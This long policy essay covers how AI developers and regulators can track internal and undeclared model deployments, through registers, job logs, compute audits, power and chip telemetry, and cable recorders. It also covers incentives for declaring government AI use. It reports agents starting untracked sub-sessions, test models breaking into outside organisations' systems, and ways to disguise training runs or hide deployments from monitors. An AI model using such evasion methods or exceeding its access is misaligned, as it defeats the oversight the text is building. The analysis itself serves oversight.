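In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that safety tests shortly before release are not enough. Tests at that stage suit products like cars, which mainly endanger their customers. A powerful model can harm the public while it is still in-house, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also noted that a model can still be stolen after it is switched off, since the company keeps the weights. A list of internal models should therefore include those in storage.

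Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use a growing number of advanced systems only in-house, possibly for their entire working lives. They acknowledged that the public knew very little about how companies did this. They proposed rules on who may use an internal system and under what conditions, with several levels of access, and a dedicated team and board to supervise its use. These controls can apply only to models that the team and board know about.

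### How a company loses track

Training a large model can take weeks, so the training program regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, to avoid losing the work in a crash. A run that saves a checkpoint every six hours for 60 days leaves 240 of them. Most are never used again, but an engineer can load and run any of them. In July 2025, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). That count may include several versions of the same model.

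Experiments can also turn into everyday tools. AI Frontiers reports that Google has an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Google's managers presumably know about that assistant, but a single team could build a similar tool to repair its own code and share it with a few colleagues. If 40 people depend on the tool six months later, it has become an internal deployment, even though no one decided to launch it.

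AI agents make the count less stable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their total use is growing rapidly. Agents can also start other agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that opened a second coding-agent session from within its own to use a software tool. A list of the sessions people started would not include the second one.

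Finally, a company may run the same model with different safeguards. Some variants, such as helpful-only versions, have different weights. Others have identical weights, but the company has switched off the filters around them, as Anthropic does when it measures how well its models can hack. A register that records only the model's name and version would not distinguish the filtered copy from the unfiltered one.

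### Building the account

A developer can start with a register of its model versions. Each version is identified by a hash, which a program calculates from the contents of the model's files. Renaming the files doesn't change the hash, but altering their contents does, even if the developer is only converting the model to a more compact number format. So each entry should also name the version the model was made from. It should list the model's safeguards, where the company stores copies, and who may run the model.

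Keeping a register of models is established practice in machine learning. MLflow, a widely used open-source program, includes one. The training program can register 240 checkpoints automatically, so nobody has to fill in a form for each one. Staff have to add a purpose only when they want to use a checkpoint for anything other than continuing the run.

Each running service also needs a named owner, a purpose and an end date. When the date arrives, the owner renews the entry or the service stops, which should catch experiments that staff have come to use as tools. The register should record when a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with containment during research and close monitoring during internal deployment. Without that record, staff may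 be relying on a model every day while the company still applies the rules for an experiment.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month in April. It asked the environments' owners to test and fix them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Before the freeze, staff had been building environments faster than the company could vet them, partly because a person had to decide each flagged case. A model register that needed human approval for every entry would probably have the same problem. Reviewers could instead concentrate on entries that remove safeguards or give a model more access.

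The next step is to make registration a condition of running a model. The company can set its servers to block any version that isn't in the register or that the user has no permission to run. The British government similarly makes funding for an algorithmic tool conditional on a promise to publish a record. Developers have described parts of such a system. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. In August 2026 it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The access levels that Stix and colleagues recommend would go further, but they remain a proposal.

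The company also needs a log of computing jobs. Supercomputing centres routinely keep one, and many use a program called Slurm to assign jobs to machines and record who ran each job, when, and on how much hardware. An AI developer would also record the hash of the model each job used. When one agent starts another, the log would identify the session that started the new agent, so that an investigator can trace the chain back to a person.

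Someone who doesn't own any of the services should then regularly compare the jobs and the chips' working hours with the register. Each part of this check is familiar, but no developer appears to have published the results of such a check.

### Tracing 7,000 hours

Suppose a developer has a small cluster of 150 accelerators. In a 30-day month, the cluster can provide up to 108,000 accelerator-hours (one accelerator-hour is one chip running for one hour). The chips' own meters show 100,000 accelerator-hours of use. Jobs that match an entry in the register account for 93,000 of these, which leaves 7,000 to explain.

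The total has to come from the meters or, for rented chips, from the cloud bill. If the company added up the hours in its job log instead, an unlogged job would be missing from both figures and the gap would disappear.

To trace the 7,000 hours, an investigator sorts them by machine and time, checks which accounts were logged in and which model files each machine had loaded, and compares those files' hashes with the register. Then the investigator asks the people concerned.

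| Cause | Hours | Was a model missing from the register? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs logged under an out-of-date version number | 2,600 | No | Correct the log |
| Hardware tests and maintenance | 1,500 | No | Give them their own category |
| Crashed jobs that restarted under a new number | 1,200 | No | Link them to the original jobs |
| A team's experimental coding assistant, now in daily use | 900 | Yes | Register it and assess its risks |
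| Sessions that registered agents started | 500 | No | Record the parent session |
| A helpful-only variant left running after a test | 200 | Yes | Stop it and find out who used it |
| Unexplained | 100 | Unknown | Keep investigating |

Models missing from the register used 1,100 hours, about 1 percent of the total. Most of the gap came from poor records of legitimate work, so it would be wrong to report that 7 percent of the company's computing was undeclared. The company couldn't have known this before tracing the hours.

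Accelerator-hours are also a poor guide to risk. The helpful-only variant used 200, equivalent to running one eight-accelerator machine for 25 hours, but it is the most worrying item in the table because it would comply with any request. The investigator should therefore look first for variants with fewer safeguards, even if they used little computing time.

For the same reason, a large company shouldn't dismiss a fixed percentage of its computing as harmless. A developer with 100,000 accelerators has 72 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. Ignoring 0.1 percent of those hours would overlook enough computing to run 100 accelerators all month.

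The 93,000 matched hours also need checking, because a job can carry the label of a registered model and run something else. The investigator could pick 300 matched jobs at random and compare the loaded files with the register. If all 300 are correct, the company can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the matched jobs are mislabelled. The company should also look for services that the register lists as active but that used no computing time. Some will have stopped, while others may be running on hardware that the total leaves out, such as a partner's machines or a cloud account that a team pays for by card. The tools that other organisations use to search cloud bills and devices can help find those.

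Even with a perfect match, the company wouldn't know what its models are used for. One registered service might use 60,000 of the 93,000 hours and answer requests from every department. To find out whether anyone uses it to write training code, the company has to look at the service's request logs or ask the staff.

### When the recorded settings are wrong

A register can list the right model but contain incorrect information about its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into machines on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The machines were connected to the internet, although the instructions stated that the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the connection.

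In six test runs, models including an internal research model broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April, but Anthropic found the six runs only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

An auditor who read the instructions would have recorded these tests as isolated, but could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside web page from one of the machines. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and says it does the same. It has also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, so a forgotten setting is more likely to leave a machine disconnected than exposed.

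Wrong records also weakened the search for incidents. The July review covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, collecting transcripts for METR to examine led Anthropic to another set of runs with internet access that the review had missed. In one of those runs, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, which brought the number of incidents to four.

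Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This method was better because it relied on traces of what had happened instead of a list of tests that staff thought were connected. Finding the four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough, since Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan.

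Training settings can also be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both try not to reward or penalise models for the reasoning they write out before answering, partly because doing so could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Both found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised it despite their policies. Anthropic traced its cases to several misconfigurations, while OpenAI's account, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, reports no clear reduction in its ability to monitor the models. A job log should therefore copy the settings from the running program, because a researcher filling in a form will probably enter what the policy requires.

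### What developers have said about monitoring

Some developers use automated systems to review what their internal agents do. The coverage of these systems gives an idea of how much of its own AI use a company can see. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its monitoring of internal coding agents missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The missed traffic came mainly from custom-built or local setups, which are also the most likely to be missing from a register.

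In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring in July did not cover some activity. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four layers of automated checks followed by a human response. OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation, and every training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it introduced in September. To apply that rule, it needs an up-to-date list of its models and a judgement of how capable each one is.

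In August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of agents based on its leading models, but it gave no percentage. It admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for the rest it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

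Apart from the outside review by Rein and Kaufman, these accounts come from the companies themselves, and a coverage percentage depends on the total used to calculate it. A company that knows of 1,000 agent sessions and monitors 999 would report 99.9 percent coverage. If another 100 sessions ran on an unregistered tool, the true figure would be about 91 percent, and nothing in the monitoring system would reveal the difference. Accelerator-hours provide a separate total to check against, because the unregistered tool still uses chips.

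Developers have published more about how their models behave than about where they run. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) is a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected behaviour, released with six reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, has more than 70 pages, but its section on internal deployment takes up less than one. Readers can learn from these publications that a model has misbehaved in-house or that staff are using it, but the publications are not meant to list internal deployments.

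A company has its own reasons to keep a list of its internal models, whatever it publishes. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught, then restored limited access after adding safeguards, as the company reported in July. To pause a model completely, a company has to find every service and agent that uses it or a copy that a team has modified. If the servers load only registered versions, staff can withdraw permission for the model and everything derived from it, then check the next day's job log and chip meters for anything still running.

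## What outsiders can infer about a developer's internal models

A developer can check its list of models against its own measurements of chip use, but a regulator outside the company has neither. As Kwon and Casper argue, regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which internal models exist, but they do have some evidence. Companies announce results, documents leak, employees talk, and data centres use a great deal of electricity.

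### Results that companies chose to publish

In 2026, the clearest public evidence of unreleased models came from mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, with a smooth flow reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra," which OpenAI introduced that month.

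The announcement contains details that a regulator could follow up. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and put it to work on 1 September, before training had finished. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. During the effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version of the model. The company's register should therefore show at least two versions in use that week, and a regulator could ask to see both entries.

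In May, OpenAI credited an internal model with disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company had credited ten more results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model." The same month, Anthropic credited a new result on the Riemann zeta function to "an unreleased research version of Claude," which had worked on it in two sessions.

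The latest example is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the geometry of spheres. The company posted a computer-checkable proof of the main result and six papers dated 4 December. OpenAI used an internal model for this work too, according to a Chinese news article, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

Outsiders can verify the main result without trusting OpenAI. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof-checking program Lean accepted a proof that the conjecture is false, although the six papers also make broader claims that this proof doesn't cover. But a correct proof doesn't show which model found it, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI for that. News coverage adds little, because articles such as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by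 credit controversy* (2026) attribute the description of the model to OpenAI. Since a company has little reason to invent an internal model, the announcements are still good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were using unreleased models, but they don't show what else those models were doing.

The companies also chose whether to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. If the same model had spent that week writing training code, outsiders would have seen nothing. The companies tend to publish successes. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had said what each of its ten solutions cost, but not how many other problems it had paid to attempt and failed to solve.

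An announcement can also leave out the facts that matter most to a regulator. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI later paused the model behind the Erdős result because of safety failures. Outsiders could have known in May that the model was in use, but OpenAI did not describe the failures until July.

### Leaks, incidents and employees

Developers sometimes reveal evidence of their internal models by accident. In March 2026, two security researchers found a draft blog post about an unannounced model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that Anthropic had left open to the public. The draft named the model, said that its training was complete and compared it with earlier models. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step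 change’ in capabilities*).

The leak happened because Anthropic's publishing software made files public unless somebody changed the setting. A regulator can't rely on mistakes like that. The Mythos draft also existed only because Anthropic was preparing a launch, and a company doesn't need a launch post for a model it never intends to release.

An incident can reveal an internal model when it affects someone outside the company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and warned that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. But victims may not notice an incident, as with two of the organisations that Claude models broke into during tests.

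Employees can name a model and describe what people use it for, which no one can learn from a power meter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. An employee may have useful information without knowing that the company has broken a rule. For example, an engineer might mention a coding assistant she uses every day, and the regulator might notice that it isn't on the company's list.

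Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building that the regulator has secured. If everyone goes, the visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. They acknowledge that interviews and whistleblower programmes may fail if few people know about a violation and those people stay loyal. A model that a dozen researchers use would be much easier to keep secret than one that the whole company uses.

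### What chips and electricity can show

Chip makers' sales records could tell a regulator roughly how many accelerators a company has bought. Researchers have also proposed official registries of AI chips and ways to check where each chip is. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that this information isn't enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are doing.

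Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, identifies them from company announcements, news reports, satellite images and permits. It estimates the power available to their computers from the number and type of chips or from the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was the largest in September and still had an estimated 946 megawatts in November.

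These figures are for capacity, and a site may use less. But suppose Colossus 2 draws the full 946 megawatts and a regulator knows this to within 10 percent. The true figure could be about 95 megawatts higher than the estimate. If each accelerator, together with its share of the server around it, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the calculation is:

95,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator ≈ 68,000 accelerators

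The regulator could therefore overlook 68,000 accelerators at a site whose location and owner are public. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days. The state laws treat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model.

A margin of 10 percent is also optimistic. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is 676 to 1,324 megawatts. At the top of the range, the site would have about 270,000 more accelerators than the estimate implies.

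Running an existing model can take far less computing than training one. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in 88 hours while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, or roughly 410,000 tokens a second. OpenAI did not say how many accelerators this took. If each produced 100 tokens a second, the agents would have needed about 4,100 accelerators, drawing less than 6 megawatts. One of the most impressive known uses of an internal model would then have used about 0.6 percent of the power of a site like Colossus 2.

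Even a perfect electricity meter would show only how much computing a site can do, not which model is running. If a company took 4,100 accelerators that were answering customers' questions and used them to run an unreleased model for its own researchers, the site's power use might hardly change.

Identifying a data centre doesn't show whose model is running there, because the owner and the user can be different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. It also notes that a company may experiment with, train and deploy models in the same data centre.

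### Cloud providers' records

A cloud provider keeps its own records of which developers rented its chips, how many and for how long, because it has to bill them. A regulator could add up the computing on a developer's bills from every provider and compare the total with what the developer declared.

Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2024 proposal for providers to act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. A developer could try to avoid attention by splitting a training run among several providers, so that each sees only a small job. A regulator that combined their records might notice, but only if each provider could recognise its part as training.

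From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to tell the federal government about any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The government still relied on developers to report their own runs.

Provider records have two serious gaps. They don't cover developers that own their data centres, and a bill for 10,000 accelerators doesn't show which models the customer ran on them. Providers could look more closely, but their customers would reasonably object to having their models and data inspected.

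### Telling training from everyday use

Researchers have tried to work out what chips are doing without looking at the data inside them. When a large model is being trained, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results in a regular cycle, often about once a second. Answering users' questions, called inference, is less regular.

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then tried 20 ways to disguise training, such as mixing a little of it into a lot of inference. The program caught most of them, but it detected only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before.

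The method depends on honest reporting. A company that controls its own servers could send the regulator false numbers, or replay numbers from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari say chips would need tamper-resistant hardware to prevent this.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, so hiding it would be expensive. But a regulator would need access to the building and probably a constant presence there, and nobody has shown that the sensor works as well on other chips.

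A meter on the main power supply would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program designed to detect the rhythm of training in a whole site's electricity use, even when the rhythm drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the program detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing to produce an equally good model.

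All the power data came from simulations in which the main training run took 90 percent of the computers' peak power. A run confined to a tenth of a site would probably be much harder to detect. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate used for the five-minute test, a site with no large training run would trigger about three alarms a day.

Even if these methods correctly classified every chip as running training or inference, they could still miss an internal deployment. When researchers use an unreleased model to write code, the chips run inference, just as they do for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the technology changes, and notes that researchers have not yet produced a full framework for governing inference.

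### Checking the work a developer declares

In another approach, which researchers call compute accounting, the developer declares its jobs and the regulator checks them. The two then work out whether the remaining chip time is enough for a serious violation. This resembles the check a developer can make with its own job log, except that the regulator doesn't take the log on trust.

It is hard to judge how long a declared job should have taken. Baker and colleagues report that chips may do anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of the work they are theoretically capable of. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^26 operations on chips with a theoretical speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. The run would take about 28 million chip-hours at 40 percent of that speed and about 37 million at 30 percent.

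A regulator who assumes 30 percent efficiency will accept 37 million hours. If the developer really reached 40 percent, it can use 9 million of those hours for something else. A regulator who assumes 40 percent prevents this but may accuse an honest, less efficient developer of hiding 9 million hours. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency and, if necessary, help developers achieve it.

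The regulator also has to confirm that the declared model did the declared work, for example by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. This is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely word each time. The paper presents a method that allows for such variation and tests it on companies that serve an open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

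For an unreleased model, the regulator would need a copy of the weights or a secure place to run them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order." Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to share the model, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models of the Llama 2 generation. At 100 seconds per token, proving the 130 billion Navier–Stokes tokens one after another would take about 400,000 years.

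Chips could also record the jobs they run. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced security features that can restrict which software a chip runs or protect data while the chip uses it. With further work, these features might produce a signed log of each job. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a recorder on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The recorder would give the regulator a hash of all the traffic, while the developer kept the contents. The regulator could later pick records at random and require the developer to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least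 one false record.

This proposal is one of the few that could expose an internal deployment, because researchers who use a model from their offices send requests into the data centre and receive answers. It would miss a model whose output never leaves the building, such as one that writes training data for its successor on the same site. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

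All these systems would need inspections. Inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables, unmetered generators and signs of tampering. They could also count the chips to check that the company had not moved any to another site. International nuclear inspectors already read monitoring equipment on site while the owner watches, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for data centres.

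| Method | How far it has got | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chips themselves | Tested on nine types of chip | Whether a chip is training a model |
| Sensor on a chip's power cables | Tested on one chip | Whether a chip is training a model |
| Power meter for a whole site | Tested in simulations | Whether a large training run is under way |
| Running declared work again | Tested on providers of an open model | Whether the declared model produced an answer |
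| Signed logs from chips | Some of the security features exist | Which software ran, if nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Recorder on outside cables | Designed but not built | Whether declared work matches the site's traffic |

### Why a hidden model is harder to find than a hidden site

Baker and colleagues distinguish finding undeclared data centres from finding undeclared work inside known ones. Outsiders are much better equipped to find large sites than to detect undeclared work inside them.

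Building a large data centre takes months or years, and the land, permits, power supply, cooling equipment and chip shipments it requires can each leave evidence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The estimates are rough, but outsiders can know that a site exists without knowing its exact size. In November, Epoch AI cut its power figure for the Huawei site from 184 to 170 megawatts, according to *AI data centers updates*.

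An undeclared model on a declared site needs no new building, chips or power supply, because these are already there for a legitimate reason. An engineer can start the model in minutes and stop it before an inspector arrives. Satellite images taken before, during and after would look the same.

The advantage applies only to large sites. Epoch AI says that data centres using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, and the estimated 6 megawatts for the Navier–Stokes agents is well below that. A developer could hide a small deployment in a small data centre or in part of a large one, but using part of a large one would be cheaper and attract less attention.

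Even a complete verification system might not cover such a deployment. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects, but OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours. Until regulators have something like the proposed traffic recorder, they are more likely to learn about such a model from its users than from any meter.

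## Making people more likely to declare

Searching for undeclared AI can also prompt people to declare deployments that the search doesn't find. A manager who hears that auditors have found another office's unlisted chatbot has more reason to list her own.

When detection is more likely, a smaller penalty can be enough to make managers declare their systems. A manager who cares only about cost will not declare a system if declaring it costs more than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that an auditor detects the omission. If declaring the system takes $4,000 of staff time and the chance of detection is 5 percent, declaring is cheaper only when the penalty exceeds $80,000 ($4,000 ÷ 0.05). At a 40 percent chance, a penalty above $10,000 is enough.

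Both figures are a little too high, because a manager who gets caught will probably have to declare the system anyway. Including the cost of that declaration lowers them to $76,000 and $6,000.

Declaring a high-impact use also commits a US agency to testing, monitoring and an appeal process, so people have the strongest reason to omit the uses that most need declaring. The penalty for omitting them must therefore be much larger. If the required safeguards add $100,000 to the cost of declaring, the penalty must exceed $260,000 under the simple formula, even at a 40 percent chance of detection.

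Managers respond to how likely they think detection is, so an agency that searches for undeclared AI should tell its staff about the searches and publish what it finds.

### Where the model fails

Tools were missing from the IRS inventory because officials either didn't know about the AI or misunderstood the rules. A fine would have done little to fix this, but the auditors' visit helped by giving officials information.

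No one fines a US federal agency for an incomplete inventory. The likely consequences are a critical audit, questions from Congress or an embarrassing news story. Any fine would come from public money, not from the official who skipped the form.

Individual staff worry more about discipline. Suppose a caseworker would get the same reprimand for admitting she used an unapproved chatbot as for getting caught using one. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, she will probably avoid the reprimand by keeping quiet. The employer has to punish concealment more severely than use, because harsher punishment for use alone doesn't give her a reason to admit it.

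### What tax returns show

The best measurements of how outside evidence affects self-reporting come from tax. US employers tell the IRS what they paid each worker, and workers report their wages with 99 percent accuracy, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The misreporting rate is about 55 percent for income that third parties report little or none of, including some rental, farm and sole-proprietor income. GAO also finds that accurate reporting is closely tied to third-party reporting, and wants the IRS to expand third-party reporting.

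The gap is so wide that third-party reporting probably accounts for a good part of it. A worker who knows that the IRS already has her wage figure expects that it would almost certainly catch a false one, so even a modest penalty should deter her. But third-party reporting doesn't explain the whole gap, because employers also withhold tax from wages before workers receive them, and a sole proprietor's accounts leave more room for honest mistakes. The IRS's estimates also rest partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and audits miss some evasion.

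### Vendors as third-party reporters

A software vendor could send each government customer a yearly list of the products it has bought, the AI features in them and the number of active accounts. The agency would compare the list with its inventory. This would help when an agency doesn't know it has AI, as well as when it is evading disclosure.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, proposed part of this in March 2026. Its draft clause would have required contractors to identify the AI systems they used on a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). If ID.me's contract had included a term like that, the IRS could have learned what its own officials had missed.

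Contractors objected that the clause was too broad. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) suggested classifying AI uses as incidental, supporting or core, and applying the clause only to core uses. GSA's June draft was much narrower. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft covered only large language models that process government data. The draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products and those "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase, a phrase it didn't define. A face-matching service doesn't need a language model, so the June draft could have missed ID.me's biometric checks.

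GSA issued the clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and included changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A policy for new contracts won't by itself identify AI in the thousands of older documents that the IRS had yet to examine.

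The comparison with tax is also imperfect in several ways. A wage statement contains the figure the worker must enter on her return, but a vendor that sold 500 chatbot licences doesn't know that one office uses them to decide claims. Employers have a reason to report wages because they deduct them from their taxable profits, while an AI vendor has no such reason and may fear that the paperwork will put customers off. The provider of a free chatbot may not know where its users work.

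An agency that builds its own model is more like a sole proprietor, because no vendor can report the model. A cloud provider could report what the agency rented, but not what the model did.

### Making declaration easier to choose

Other measures change the cost of declaring, the cost of staying silent or the chance of detection.

| Measure | Effect on the decision to declare | Uses it tends to miss |
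|---|---|---|
| Registration before funding or security approval | An undeclared project can't start | Free tools and features that vendors add later |
| Short form for low-risk uses | Declaring takes less time | Risky uses that staff file as routine |
| Approved alternative | Staff have less to hide | Tasks that the approved tool does badly |
| Ban on unapproved tools | Admitting use becomes more dangerous | Use on personal devices |
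| Amnesty | Admitting past use becomes safer | Use by people who distrust the promise |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Detection becomes more likely | Systems that few people know about |

Requiring registration before funding is the most promising of these options for new projects. If a $200,000 project can't start without an entry, $4,000 of paperwork is a small expense, and nobody has to search for the omission later. The UK already does this for algorithmic tools, although the growth in its public records can't be attributed to the funding condition alone. The condition also needs enforcement, as the US Department of Agriculture's neglected rule on security approval shows.

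Short forms make declaring cheaper. If the cost falls from $4,000 to $200, a penalty above $4,000 is enough to make declaring the cheaper choice, even at a 5 percent chance of detection. But light reporting can hide risky uses in general categories. For example, the Coalition for Government Procurement's "supporting" category covers custom workflows that help with a contractor's work without driving it, which could include a hospital's clinical summaries.

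An agency can keep the short form and still catch many of these cases. The form should ask whether the output influences a decision about a person, and a "yes" should require a full entry. Since some people will answer wrongly, the inventory office should also interview the staff responsible for a random sample of short entries. If 20 of an agency's 200 short entries are actually high-impact, a sample of 30 has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. The office could then look for the same mistake in similar entries.

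### Bans, alternatives and amnesties

Some employers ban AI tools because of a real danger. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. But in a survey of 6,000 knowledge workers by the software company Software AG, 46 percent said they would keep using unapproved tools even if their employer banned them, according to Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees*. The question was hypothetical and a vendor asked it, but taken at face value, the answers suggest that a ban would stop some use and make the rest harder to see.

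Bans can also push AI use onto personal devices. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, who could end up working more slowly than their colleagues if they gave up AI. Eight of them worked for companies that disallowed it. Some used it secretly, and three participants described using it on a personal laptop to protect themselves. This group is very small and has an unusually strong need for the tools, so the interviews show that AI use does move to personal devices but give little indication of how often.

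An agency could measure displacement when it blocks a site. Suppose 400 employees use a chatbot each week before the block, and 250 of them then move to an approved alternative. The other 150 have stopped using chatbots or moved to other tools. The agency can't tell which from its network logs, but if it is large enough, a list experiment before and after the block could give a rough estimate. If most of the 150 have moved to their phones, the agency has lost information about their use and may not have protected its data.

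Long reporting forms could have the same effect, because a caseworker who must complete one before trying a chatbot may decide not to mention it. The inventory office can reduce this risk by filling in what it already knows from contracts and account records, and asking staff only what they use the tool for.

Approved tools give staff a legitimate option, but they don't end unapproved use. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* cites an EY survey in which 72 percent of federal respondents and 59 percent of state and local respondents said their agency provided an AI tool. Thomson Reuters reports that 27 percent of government professionals use tools their organisation has not sanctioned. The two surveys covered different people, and neither compared the same staff before and after they got a tool, so they can't show whether approved tools reduced unapproved use.

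An amnesty lets staff admit past AI use without punishment. GovLoop's *The Silent Risk in Government AI* recommends that agencies offer amnesties, and the Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises organisations to make staff feel safe about disclosing AI use. Published before-and-after results are hard to find. An agency could test the effect by offering an amnesty in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing how many new uses each half declares.

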